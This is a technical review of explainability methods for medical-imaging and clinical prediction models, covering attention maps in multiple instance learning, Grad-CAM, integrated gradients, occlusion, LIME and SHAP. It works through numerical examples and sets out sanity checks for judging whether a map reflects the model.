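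To remedy this, they combined the attention of 20 models. For the cell measurements, the share of bad explanations fell from 6–11% to zero. On the hardest random-number task, it fell from 69% to 15%, but only to 32% when all 20 models had the same design. A team that does this should use the same 20 models for the prediction, or the map will show the attention of a different system from the one making the prediction.

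Chraki and colleagues looked at evidence against a label as well as for it. They used tasks from *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) built from images of handwritten digits. In the Four Bags task, a bag's class depends only on the digits 8 and 9. A bag belongs to class 1 if it has an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it has a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it has both and class 0 if it has neither. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2.

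A standard attention model sorted the bags almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.1. The researchers then ranked the digits by attention to find the supporting ones, and reversed the ranking to find the refuting ones. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the right digits rank above the others, and averaged the two scores. Attention scored 53.1, against 31.2 for random weights.

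Attention's average score combines 86.8 on supporting digits with an implied score of about 19 on refuting ones, which is worse than the roughly 32 that random weights would get. This is probably because an 8 gets the same high weight whether the question is about a class it supports or one it rules out.

The model had learned the difference, although its attention weights did not show it. When the researchers passed the digits through the same network one at a time and used its outputs as the explanation, that explanation scored 87.7.

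Their own method, CAR-MIL, trains a second set of attention weights alongside the first. Both sets use the same patch features and the same classifier. Training minimises

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div

where L_cls penalises wrong predictions from the first set, L_diff rewards the second set for giving the correct class less support than the first does, and L_div keeps the two sets of raw scores close together. The settings α and λ control how much the last two terms count. The second map is meant to show which patches would weaken the prediction if they had more weight.

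On Four Bags, CAR-MIL scored 89.7, with an AUC of 99.6. Its score on supporting digits was 86.8, the same as for standard attention, so the whole improvement came from the second map, which shows the refuting digits. On a harder task, where the label depends on pairs of consecutive digits, the supporting map also improved, from 76.9 to 85.7.

The gains on real slides are smaller. On Camelyon16, a public set of lymph node slides with outlined tumours, the match between attention and tumour was 93.2 for the standard model and either 94.8 or 91.7 for CAR-MIL, depending on how the method measures the distance between the two sets of scores. The AUC for the TP53 mutation rose from 74.0 to as much as 78.1, but results varied by about 4 points between runs. None of the slide collections has labels for evidence against a diagnosis, so the second map, the method's main novelty, remains untested on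 tissue beyond a few illustrations. The second map also depends heavily on the distance measure. On a set of breast slides, the two maps were negatively correlated with one measure (−0.67) and weakly correlated with the other (0.20, with wide variation).

High accuracy did not guarantee a good map on real tissue either. TransMIL, a transformer for slides, had an AUC of 99.9 on Camelyon16, but its rollout map scored only 28.2 against the tumour outlines. TransMIL approximates its attention, which may partly explain the gap.

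### Models that add up patch by patch

Javed and colleagues suggest changing the classifier so that nobody has to guess at contributions. A standard model pools the patches and then classifies the result. An additive model applies the classifier ψ to each weighted patch and adds up the outputs:

logit = ψ(a_1 z_1) + … + ψ(a_N z_N)

Every patch now has a positive or negative contribution to each diagnosis, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. With a linear classifier, the two designs are equivalent apart from the constant term, so a team that already has such a model can show contributions instead of weights without changing the model. The sums are exact only for the current weights, because removing a patch still shifts weight to the others, as in the three-patch example.

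The change had little effect on AUC for lung cancer types (0.946 to 0.941) and kidney cancer types (0.978 to 0.983), and raised it on Camelyon16 from 0.750 to 0.846. Within the same additive model, the contribution map matched a pathologist's tumour outlines better than the attention map did, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 and 0.36. Both are far below the 93.2 out of 100 that Chraki and colleagues report for plain attention on the same collection. The two studies aren't strictly comparable because they prepared the slides differently. But the later one used an encoder trained on pathology images and had a much more accurate model, so better patch features probably improve a map more than a better formula does.

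Additive maps are most useful for finding faults in a model. In one case the model classified a healthy lymph node as malignant, and the attention map did not show why. The additive map showed that the error came from a germinal centre, a normal cluster of immune cells, and the researchers found the same mistake on other slides.

An additive classifier can't respond to combinations of patches. Javed and colleagues found no practical case where this mattered, but on the consecutive-digits task Chraki and colleagues measured an AUC of 81.0 for the additive model, compared with 85.7 for standard attention and 94.6 for TransMIL. The additive model could also perform worse when a diagnosis depends on two findings appearing together. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing how well a model's behaviour fits readable rules about combinations of tissue features.

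Other designs try to name what the model found. *SI-MIL* (2023) trains a standard model together with a linear one that uses measured properties of the tissue, such as the shape of cell nuclei. Sun and colleagues' model instead selects the patches with the most attention, measures how closely each matches pathology terms describing tumour tissue, and predicts from a weighted sum of the matches. Its AUC and accuracy were above 0.9 on two public datasets, where 87.1% and 85.3% of the top 20 patches lay inside the tumour.

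The names can be wrong, however. The image-and-text model that does the matching scored patches of fat cells highly for "fibrous tissue", so the researchers had a pathologist check example patches for every term and dropped the terms that failed. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), the network learns its own concepts, so nobody has to write a list in advance, but a person has to work out what each concept means.

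### Choices that change the picture

Two people can draw very different maps from the same network. These choices matter most:

- **Scaling.** Ilse and colleagues stretch the weights of each image so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 turn into 1, 0.4 and 0. Chraki and colleagues stretch the raw scores instead, which would put the middle patch at 0.61. Either way, every slide gets a brightest spot. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 become 1, 0 and 0, so a healthy slide with almost even attention can look as alarming as a cancerous one. Multiplying each weight by the number of patches, so that 1 means average attention, allows a fair comparison between slides.
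- **Ranks.** Converting weights to percentiles brings out faint differences, but it always places a tenth of the patches in the top tenth, whatever the slide contains.
- **The formula for the weights.** Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, squeeze the raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 before applying the softmax. No patch can then have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the weights look nearly flat until someone stretches them.
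- **Smoothing.** Blurring the map or averaging overlapping patches removes the blocky look. It also spreads colour into neighbouring tissue, so a bright patch just outside a tumour can appear to cover its edge.
- **Cut-off.** Showing only the patches above a threshold makes a cleaner picture and hides how arbitrary the threshold is. Hashimoto and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a highlighted patch really differs from similar normal tissue, with a correction for having picked the patch because of its high attention. A patch that passes is unusual, but the prediction may still not depend on it.
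- **Layer and head.** The last layer and rollout can rank patches in opposite orders, and averaging the heads can wash out a strong signal in one of them. Ayyar and colleagues keep the heads separate until the end and discard weights that are not well above each head's average. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this raised the correlation between the map and where people looked from 0.41 to 0.45, which is a small gain in plausibility. Picking the head that looks best on each scan is worse than any fixed rule, because with 144 tables to choose from, one of them will probably highlight the lesion by chance.

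A team should settle these choices on development cases, apply them unchanged to every patient, and keep the raw weights so that others can redraw the map.

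## Explaining a trained model from outside: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

A post-hoc explainer doesn't need a network with attention. Unlike most attention maps, it explains a specific output, such as the logit for pneumonia, so each diagnosis gets its own explanation.

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need the network's gradients, so whoever runs them must have the model file. Occlusion, LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run the model on altered inputs, which a hospital can do with a commercial product if the vendor allows thousands of runs. All of these methods except Grad-CAM compare the patient with a reference, which may be a black image, a covered region or a group of other patients. The choice of reference can change the explanation a great deal, and the finished picture rarely shows which one was used.

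### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last grids of a convolutional network, also called channels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose them as a compromise, because earlier layers capture less of what an object is and the layers after them lose track of position. The method takes one run forward through the network and part of a run backward:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the channels A_1, A_2 and so on, and the score y for the chosen diagnosis before its conversion to a probability.
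2. Compute the gradient of y for every cell of every channel, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each channel to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k.
4. Add up the channels using these weights, and replace every negative total with zero: map = max(0, α_1 A_1 + α_2 A_2 + …).

The software then stretches the map over the scan. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had only 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would cover a 2.5 cm square. The smooth edges of the coloured area come from the stretching, so a radiologist shouldn't read them as the outline of a lesion.

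Step 4 sets negative totals to zero, which removes evidence against the diagnosis from the map. Suppose channel 1 has a weight of 0.5 and an activation (the value in a cell) of 4 at the top left, while channel 2 has a weight of −1 and an activation of 3 at the top right. The totals are 2 and −3, so the map shows 2 at the top left and 0 at the top right. The evidence against the diagnosis was stronger than the evidence for it, but the top right now looks the same as a region that made no difference.

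Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because these probably belong to other categories in the image, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted other objects. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a doctor reading a scan may want to see the evidence against cancer. They also suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map of the evidence against a category. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the second map shows 3 at the top right. A team that displays both maps should use the same colour scale for them, or weak evidence in one will look as strong as good evidence in the other.

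The averaging in step 3 causes a different error. Draelos and Carin (2020) first reported it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a channel might have two cells, the left with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 3, and the right with an activation of 4 and a gradient of −1. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the cells 1 and 4 and colours the right one more brightly. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 3 and −4, which shows that the right cell lowered the score.

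HiResCAM multiplies each channel's activations by their gradients cell by cell, then adds up the products over the channels. If the network ends in a single layer that weights every cell separately, these products add up to the score apart from a constant, so the positive ones mark only places that raised it. Many networks, including Sourget and colleagues' chest X-ray network, instead average each channel into one feature before the last layer. Every cell of a channel then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture. Checking how the network ends therefore helps before choosing between them. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends both methods to three-dimensional scans and attributes Grad-CAM's highlighting of wrong locations to its averaging of the gradients.

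Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't cover vision transformers, where Grad-CAM treats the patch tokens as the cells of a grid. On the breast MRI transformer that Poolpol and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on most measures of faithfulness.

A model can misdiagnose an image even when its Grad-CAM map highlights the lesion. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) show a breast ultrasound image of a benign lesion that a transformer classified as malignant with 79% confidence. The Grad-CAM map for "malignant" covered the middle of the lesion. They suggest that the model had responded to asymmetry or irregular margins, which is possible, but the map can't confirm it.

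They also recommend considering the quality of the explanations when choosing a model. The transformer that produced their clearest maps classified 81% of the ultrasound images correctly, while another classified 90% correctly. Giving up nine percentage points of accuracy for clearer maps seems a bad trade unless somebody has shown that the maps help doctors catch the extra errors.

Grad-CAM has also exposed a shortcut in a network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell pictures of doctors from pictures of nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

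### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in the input, which can be misleading when a network's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises with the input until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient would rate the input as irrelevant, although the whole output is due to it.

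Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that is supposed to contain no evidence. It moves from there to the patient's image in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. The share of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x

where x is the patient's image, b is the baseline and F is the network's output. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, which is the whole output.

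The shares add up to F(x) − F(b). If the network returns 0.83 for a scan and 0.03 for the baseline, the pixels' shares sum to 0.80. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the computed sum within 5% of F(x) − F(b), and they advise checking the sum and adding steps if the gap is larger.

A black image is the usual baseline for photographs because it contains no objects, but in a scan a dark area can be a sign of disease. A collapsed lung leaves air in the chest, which appears on an X-ray as a dark area without the normal lung markings. Suppose a pixel in that area has a brightness of 0.05, a healthy lung would have 0.35 there, and the average gradient is −2 because darker pixels raise the score. (In practice the average would differ somewhat between baselines.) With a black baseline, the pixel's share is 0.05 × −2, or −0.10, so it seems to count slightly against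 a collapsed lung. With a healthy lung as the baseline, its share is (0.05 − 0.35) × −2, or +0.60. A completely black pixel would get exactly zero from a black baseline, however much the network depended on it.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore want a baseline that meets three conditions. The network must find no evidence of the disease in it, it must look like a scan that could exist, and it must resemble the patient's own scan. They had generative models, which are networks that produce images, draw a healthy version of each patient's scan. Then they measured how much of the attribution fell outside the areas that experts had marked as diseased:

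| Baseline | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Pressure recording of the gullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 92% | 65% | 85% |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 87% | 81% | 89% |
| Random noise | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| 50 training images, averaged results | 92% | 75% | 83% |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion model) | 85% | 60% | 75% |

No ordinary baseline was best on every dataset. A blurred baseline did better than a black one on chest X-rays but much worse on brain MRI. The generated scans did better than the ordinary baselines on all three datasets, but on chest X-rays 85% of the attribution still fell outside the marked area.

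These percentages measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since the network may well use something outside the marked area. To test this, Geiger and colleagues took the map from the black baseline, deleted everything outside the experts' marks, and replaced the image's pixels in the order given by the resulting map. The network's confidence should have fallen quickly if the map were faithful, but it didn't on any of the datasets. They couldn't tell whether the network was using information from elsewhere or whether the altered images had simply confused it. So although the healthy baseline makes cleaner maps and its arithmetic is sound, it's still unclear how much more faithful those maps are.

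Using a generator also brings a second model into the explanation. If the generator changes a rib while making a lung look healthy, the rib can receive some of the attribution. Of the two generators that Geiger and colleagues tried, only one used feedback from the classifier to define what "healthy" looked like, which risks circularity.

The result of integrated gradients depends on the path as well as its starting point. The midpoint between a black image and a chest X-ray is the same X-ray at half brightness, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that training doesn't constrain the gradients at such points, yet they get the same weight in the average as any others.

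Sundararajan and colleagues' medical example shows how hard a result can be to interpret. They used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions received positive shares and the interiors negative ones, from which they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but as in the lung example, another baseline could have changed the sign of the interior. A team should therefore repeat such an analysis with at least two baselines before drawing conclusions about lesions.

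### Occlusion

Occlusion, a direct experiment on the network, is the easiest method to explain to a doctor. Someone covers one square of the scan, runs the network again and notes how far the probability falls, then moves the square and repeats. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel squares takes 196 runs, or 729 if the square moves by half its width each time.

When covering part of an image lowers the predicted probability, the meaning of that drop depends on what was used as the cover. A grey square over a lung may look like a solid mass, and a black one may look like trapped air. The drop then reflects both the loss of the covered region and the addition of a feature that wasn't in the original image.

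Poolpol and colleagues' results show how large the second effect can be. They hid more and more of each breast MRI and averaged the network's confidence along the way. With black squares, the average was 0.355 when they hid patches in random order and 0.347 when they started with the patches Grad-CAM ranked highest, so it hardly mattered what was under the squares. Their black was an extreme choice, far darker than any real pixel. When they filled the squares with the darkest value in each image instead, the averages were 0.476 and 0.323. They prefer to block attention to the hidden patches inside the transformer, so that nothing has to replace them. This gave 0.512 and 0.336, but it works only for transformers and requires access to the code.

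Hiding one square at a time also fails when a scan contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a network returns 0.95 for a scan with two nodules, 0.93 if either one is covered and 0.10 if both are. The map is almost blank because covering either nodule alone lowers the output by only 0.02, although together they account for nearly the whole prediction. LIME and SHAP address this by hiding several parts at once in many combinations.

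### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to its behaviour around one case. For images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the work into three steps:

1. Segmentation: divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
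2. Perturbation: make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and run the network on all of them.
3. Fitting: find the weighted sum of "present" and "absent" superpixels that best predicts the network's outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most.

The third step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z, where f is the network and g is the surrogate. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit g to a small number of superpixels so that people can take it in. In the example of the two nodules, some copies lack both, so LIME can give each nodule a substantial weight.

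LIME also works on patient records. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A standard Grad-CAM map doesn't show evidence against a prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the surrogate can't express some kinds of model behaviour. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of superpixels will reveal that, because the tone is everywhere. The same would be true of a network that had learned to recognise the exposure settings of one hospital's X-ray machine. The surrogate may also fit badly if the network's behaviour is complicated even for images close to this patient's. The fit is easy to measure, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user. In 2016, explaining a single prediction of an image network took about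 ten minutes. Computers are faster now, but LIME still has to run the network many times for every image.

The most common criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025), is that two runs on the same patient can give different explanations, because each run generates its own randomly altered copies of the case. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this on a well-known breast tumour dataset. They explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 altered copies each time and asking for the five most important of 30 measurements. Only three measurements appeared in all 100 explanations.

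The instability was much worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from intensive care records, using 25 variables for each of 24 hours, or 600 inputs. Zhou and colleagues explained the predictions for two patients 20 times each and compared every pair of runs. The same input ranked as most important in both runs in only 37% of pairs for one patient and 31% for the other, so a doctor who ran the explanation twice would usually have seen a different main reason for the same warning.

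Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same copies and give the same explanation every time, but this only hides the problem, because another seed would still give a different explanation. Zhou and colleagues instead test whether the top-ranked input is far enough ahead of the second to keep its place in a repeat run, and draw more copies if it isn't. With up to 100,000 copies, the top three inputs were the same in every run for both patients.

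But more copies can't remove the effect of the other settings. *Green LIME* warns that changing the kernel width can produce conflicting results. *GLIME* (2023) compares different ways of filling the removed parts of an image. Even with more than 2,000 copies, their lists of the most influential regions overlapped by less than 0.7 on average, where 1 means identical. A perfectly stable surrogate can still describe the network poorly. Zhou and colleagues themselves doubt that a short weighted sum can represent a network that follows a patient over time.

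### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which the total rises when that member joins, taken over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule by treating a model's inputs as the members and its output as the winnings.

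Take a model with two inputs, A and B. Its output is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The shares are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, which add to the starting value of 0.10 to give the output of 0.80. Occlusion would have given A 0.60 and B 0.50, a total of 1.10, which is more than the 0.70 difference between the starting value and the output.

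A adds 0.20 on its own and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it equally between them. A doctor who sees only the average, a bar of 0.40 for A, can't tell that half of it depends on B.

For n inputs, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all the groups of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

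Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive method with three properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof shows how to divide the output once the values v(S) are known, but not how to choose those values, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is correct, as people sometimes claim. A network with 21 inputs can't run on 15 of them, so the analyst has to decide what v(S) is. How to divide the output is also partly a matter of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Starting from zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, which limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

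Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every combination of inputs, or about 2.1 million combinations for 21 inputs. Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of them and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but weights the combinations so that the answer approaches the Shapley values. Deep SHAP is faster because it passes the contributions backward through the network's layers, but it assumes that the inputs are independent and the network is roughly linear.

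A display should also state its units. A share of 0.40 on the probability scale is 40 percentage points, but on the logit scale it multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% risk to only 14%.

### Correlated laboratory values

SHAP calculates a model's output without a given laboratory value by substituting values from other patients and averaging the resulting outputs. The marginal version draws these values from all patients, while the conditional version draws them only from patients whose known values resemble this patient's. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but laboratory values are often closely related, so the two can differ.

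Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. A hypothetical network uses only creatinine, and its logit is twice the number of standard deviations by which creatinine exceeds the average. The two values have a correlation of 0.8, and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both.

The marginal version gives creatinine 2.0 and urea 0. In the conditional version, knowing only the urea suggests a creatinine of 0.8, and so a logit of 1.6. If urea comes first, it adds 1.6 and creatinine adds 0.4. If creatinine comes first, it adds 2.0 and urea adds nothing. The averages are 1.2 for creatinine and 0.8 for urea, so urea gets 40% of the credit even though the network ignores it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports the same effect for a related measure of importance over a whole dataset, in which an unused variable scores 1.28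 under the conditional version and exactly 0 under the marginal one.

Both answers are valid. *DynSHAP* (2026) describes the marginal version as what the model would predict "if we intervened on feature X", and the conditional version as what it would predict for a realistic sample with that value. Someone checking whether a network uses a patient's ethnicity needs the marginal version, because the conditional one could show an effect of ethnicity even if the network doesn't use it. The conditional version may be preferable for learning which tests carry information about the disease.

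The marginal version is flawed too, because it creates impossible patients. Haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, is normally about three times the haemoglobin level in grams per decilitre. If SHAP keeps a patient's haemoglobin of 7 and fills in someone else's haematocrit of 45%, it runs the network on a combination that no patient has. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such combinations can make the attributions misleading when the data are highly correlated. It also describes a cruder version that produces even more of these combinations because it draws every missing value separately. The analysts in its study rated that version the clearest, so ease of reading is not a good basis for choosing a method.

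Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but allowed the calculation to be simplified by assuming that the inputs are unrelated. If a paper reports only "SHAP values", readers therefore can't tell which version produced them. One practical solution is to group closely related tests and report a single share for each group. In the kidney example, creatinine and urea together get 2.0 in both versions.

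### The choice of background patients

The patients who supply the missing values are called the background. Every SHAP explanation starts from the model's average output for these patients, so each feature's share is measured against that average.

Suppose age adds 0.05 to a model's logit for every year, and the patient is 70. Against a background with an average age of 50, her age has a share of +1.0. Against patients on a geriatric ward with an average age of 80, the share is −0.5. The model and its prediction are the same, but her age counts towards the disease on one chart and against it on the other. (In a model that only adds up its terms, as this one does, the shares match the points on a nomogram apart from scale and starting point.)

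SHAP's explanations also depend on chance if the background is small. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a small network to predict death in hospital from the records of 44,918 admissions to intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and compared the explanations. The variance of the shares for both age and platelet count was about 14 times smaller with 1,000 patients in the background than with 100, the number that SHAP's documentation suggests is enough.

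The ranking of the variables was steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle. Even with 1,000 background patients, agreement on the exact order averaged only 0.64, where 1 means identical. It is probably safe to conclude from such a chart that age matters more than potassium, but not that sodium ranks seventh and chloride eighth. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background patients, so Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a trial with 100 patients and then using as many as the available time allows. They tested one network on one dataset, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other models.

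*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) also recommends changing the composition of the background. In its data on hospital deaths, the smaller group made up 8.8% of cases. A background with equal numbers from both groups changed the ranking of the variables and removed most of the odd points from the chart, such as a patient whose age seemed to work against the general trend. The paper counts this as an improvement. It may be, but the paper acknowledges that some odd points could be real patients for whom the model behaves differently. The balanced version also compares each patient with an artificial population in which half the patients die. For a doctor, the natural background is usually the kind of patient she sees, and the chart should state which patients were used.

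### What the clinician sees

All these methods can show their results as a coloured picture or a bar chart, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

| Method | Typical display | A careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Soft patches of colour over the scan, usually red for the highest values | "Something around here raised the score for this diagnosis." |
| Integrated gradients | Fine speckles, sometimes in two colours for raising and lowering | "Compared with a black image, these pixels account for most of the difference in the score." |
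| Occlusion | A coarse grid of coloured squares | "Covering this square with grey lowered the probability by this much." |
| LIME | A few regions left visible on a grey image, or a short list of findings for and against | "Near this case, a simple model that imitates the network gives these parts the most weight." |
| SHAP | Bars pushing the estimate up or down from an average starting value | "Compared with these background patients, this value raised the model's estimate by this much." |

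Few busy doctors will read a display this carefully unless the wording is on the screen. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) and found that attributions improved clinicians' impressions of a system more clearly than their decisions.

### An attribution is not a cause of disease

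Stan and colleagues warn against reading attributions as causes, which is easy to forget when looking at a bar chart. An input can be useful to a model for many reasons other than causing the outcome. But if smoking, blood pressure and creatinine have the longest bars, the chart looks like a list of risk factors, and a patient may reasonably ask which of them to change.

A feature that receives a large share of the prediction may be a consequence of the disease or its treatment. For a network that detects collapsed lungs, an explainer could assign a large share to the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. The tube is good evidence that the lung collapsed, but removing it would not help the patient.

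Even the direction of a bar can mislead. In a simulated diabetes example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), high values of one input get negative shares, as if they protected against the disease. This can happen, for example, when a model uses a patient's blood sugar and whether she has just eaten. A high reading is less suspicious after a large meal than after a night without food, so the model correctly lowers its estimate when she has eaten. The chart then shows a bar for "recent meal" that points away from diabetes. The bar accurately reflects how the model works, but it does not mean that large meals prevent diabetes.

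A better SHAP calculation can't establish what causes what from the patient data alone, because the same data can fit several causal explanations. Researchers also need outside knowledge, such as a trial or an established mechanism. The display can still be accurate if it labels a bar "raised the model's estimate" rather than "risk factor".

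## Checking that a map or attribution reflects the model

Explainers sometimes label an input as having raised the model's estimate when it didn't, and the resulting picture looks just as convincing as a correct one. A developer who has the model file and some cases not used in training can test for this error with the checks below, starting with the one that takes the least work.

### Randomise the weights

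Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the heat map again. This erases what the network learned about the disease, so if the new map looks like the original, the original can't have depended on that learning. They randomised the last layer first, then worked backward layer by layer, comparing the new map with the original at each step.

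On photographs, Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals passing back through the network, produced nearly the same map even with every weight random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a network.

With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new values, with their plus and minus signs kept, fell to about zero almost immediately. The shape remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradients are. A team should therefore calculate the correlation with the signs kept instead of comparing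 the maps by eye.

A second version of the test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network memorises these random diagnoses but performs no better than chance on new cases. If its maps match those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the relationship between scans and diagnoses. This version requires a full training run.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, randomised only the final classifying layer of a brain MRI network and compared the maps from before and after on 60 images. The correlation between the original and new maps was 0.330 for Grad-CAM, 0.920 for the related method LayerCAM and 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, another related method. Eigen-CAM's maps could not change, because it extracts the main pattern from the network's internal grids without using the classifier. LayerCAM's result is more worrying because,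 of the eight existing methods compared, it most often placed its brightest point inside the tumour (31% of images, against 20% for Grad-CAM), so a team choosing by appearance might well have picked it.

Attention weights are computed in layers before the classifier, so a last-layer attention map or a rollout map stays exactly the same if only the classifier changes. To test the map, a team has to randomise the earlier layers. If the map then changes, it depends on how the network combines the patches, but the test doesn't show how the classifier uses the result to reach a diagnosis.

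A failed check can also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. When an image contains only one object, almost any method will highlight it, whatever the network's weights. The paper instead combined several objects in each image and trained networks whose answer depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network.

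Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, passed a method if the old and new maps of one X-ray were less alike than the maps of two different X-rays. Guided backpropagation passed on both of their datasets. Five of the eight methods they tried failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, but only two failed on X-rays of pneumonia. Reporting the similarity itself is more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

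### Hide or restore the top-ranked regions

Randomisation shows that a map depends on the model somehow. Whether it ranks the regions correctly is a separate matter, which the deletion test addresses:

1. Divide the scan into patches and rank them by their brightness on the map.
2. Hide the top 5%, run the network again and record its confidence in the diagnosis.
3. Hide the next 5%, and continue until the whole image is gone.
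4. Plot the confidence against the share hidden and take the area under the curve, which is the average confidence along the way.
5. Repeat with the patches in random order.

Suppose the model's confidence starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 as successive quarters of the image are hidden in the map's order. The area under the confidence curve is 0.30. If hiding patches in random order gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the area is 0.55, so the patches the map ranks highest matter more than most. The insertion test instead starts from an empty image and restores the top patches first, so a high area is good.

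As with occlusion, whatever replaces the hidden patch can make the image unnatural, which can itself lower the model's confidence. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, trained a generative model on slides of healthy tissue and used it to paint over the highlighted regions. They report that the test then predicted the performance of different explainers with 71% precision, up from 42%. The method suits maps that explain a cancer diagnosis, but it would do little for a map explaining "no cancer", because it would replace healthy tissue with more healthy tissue.

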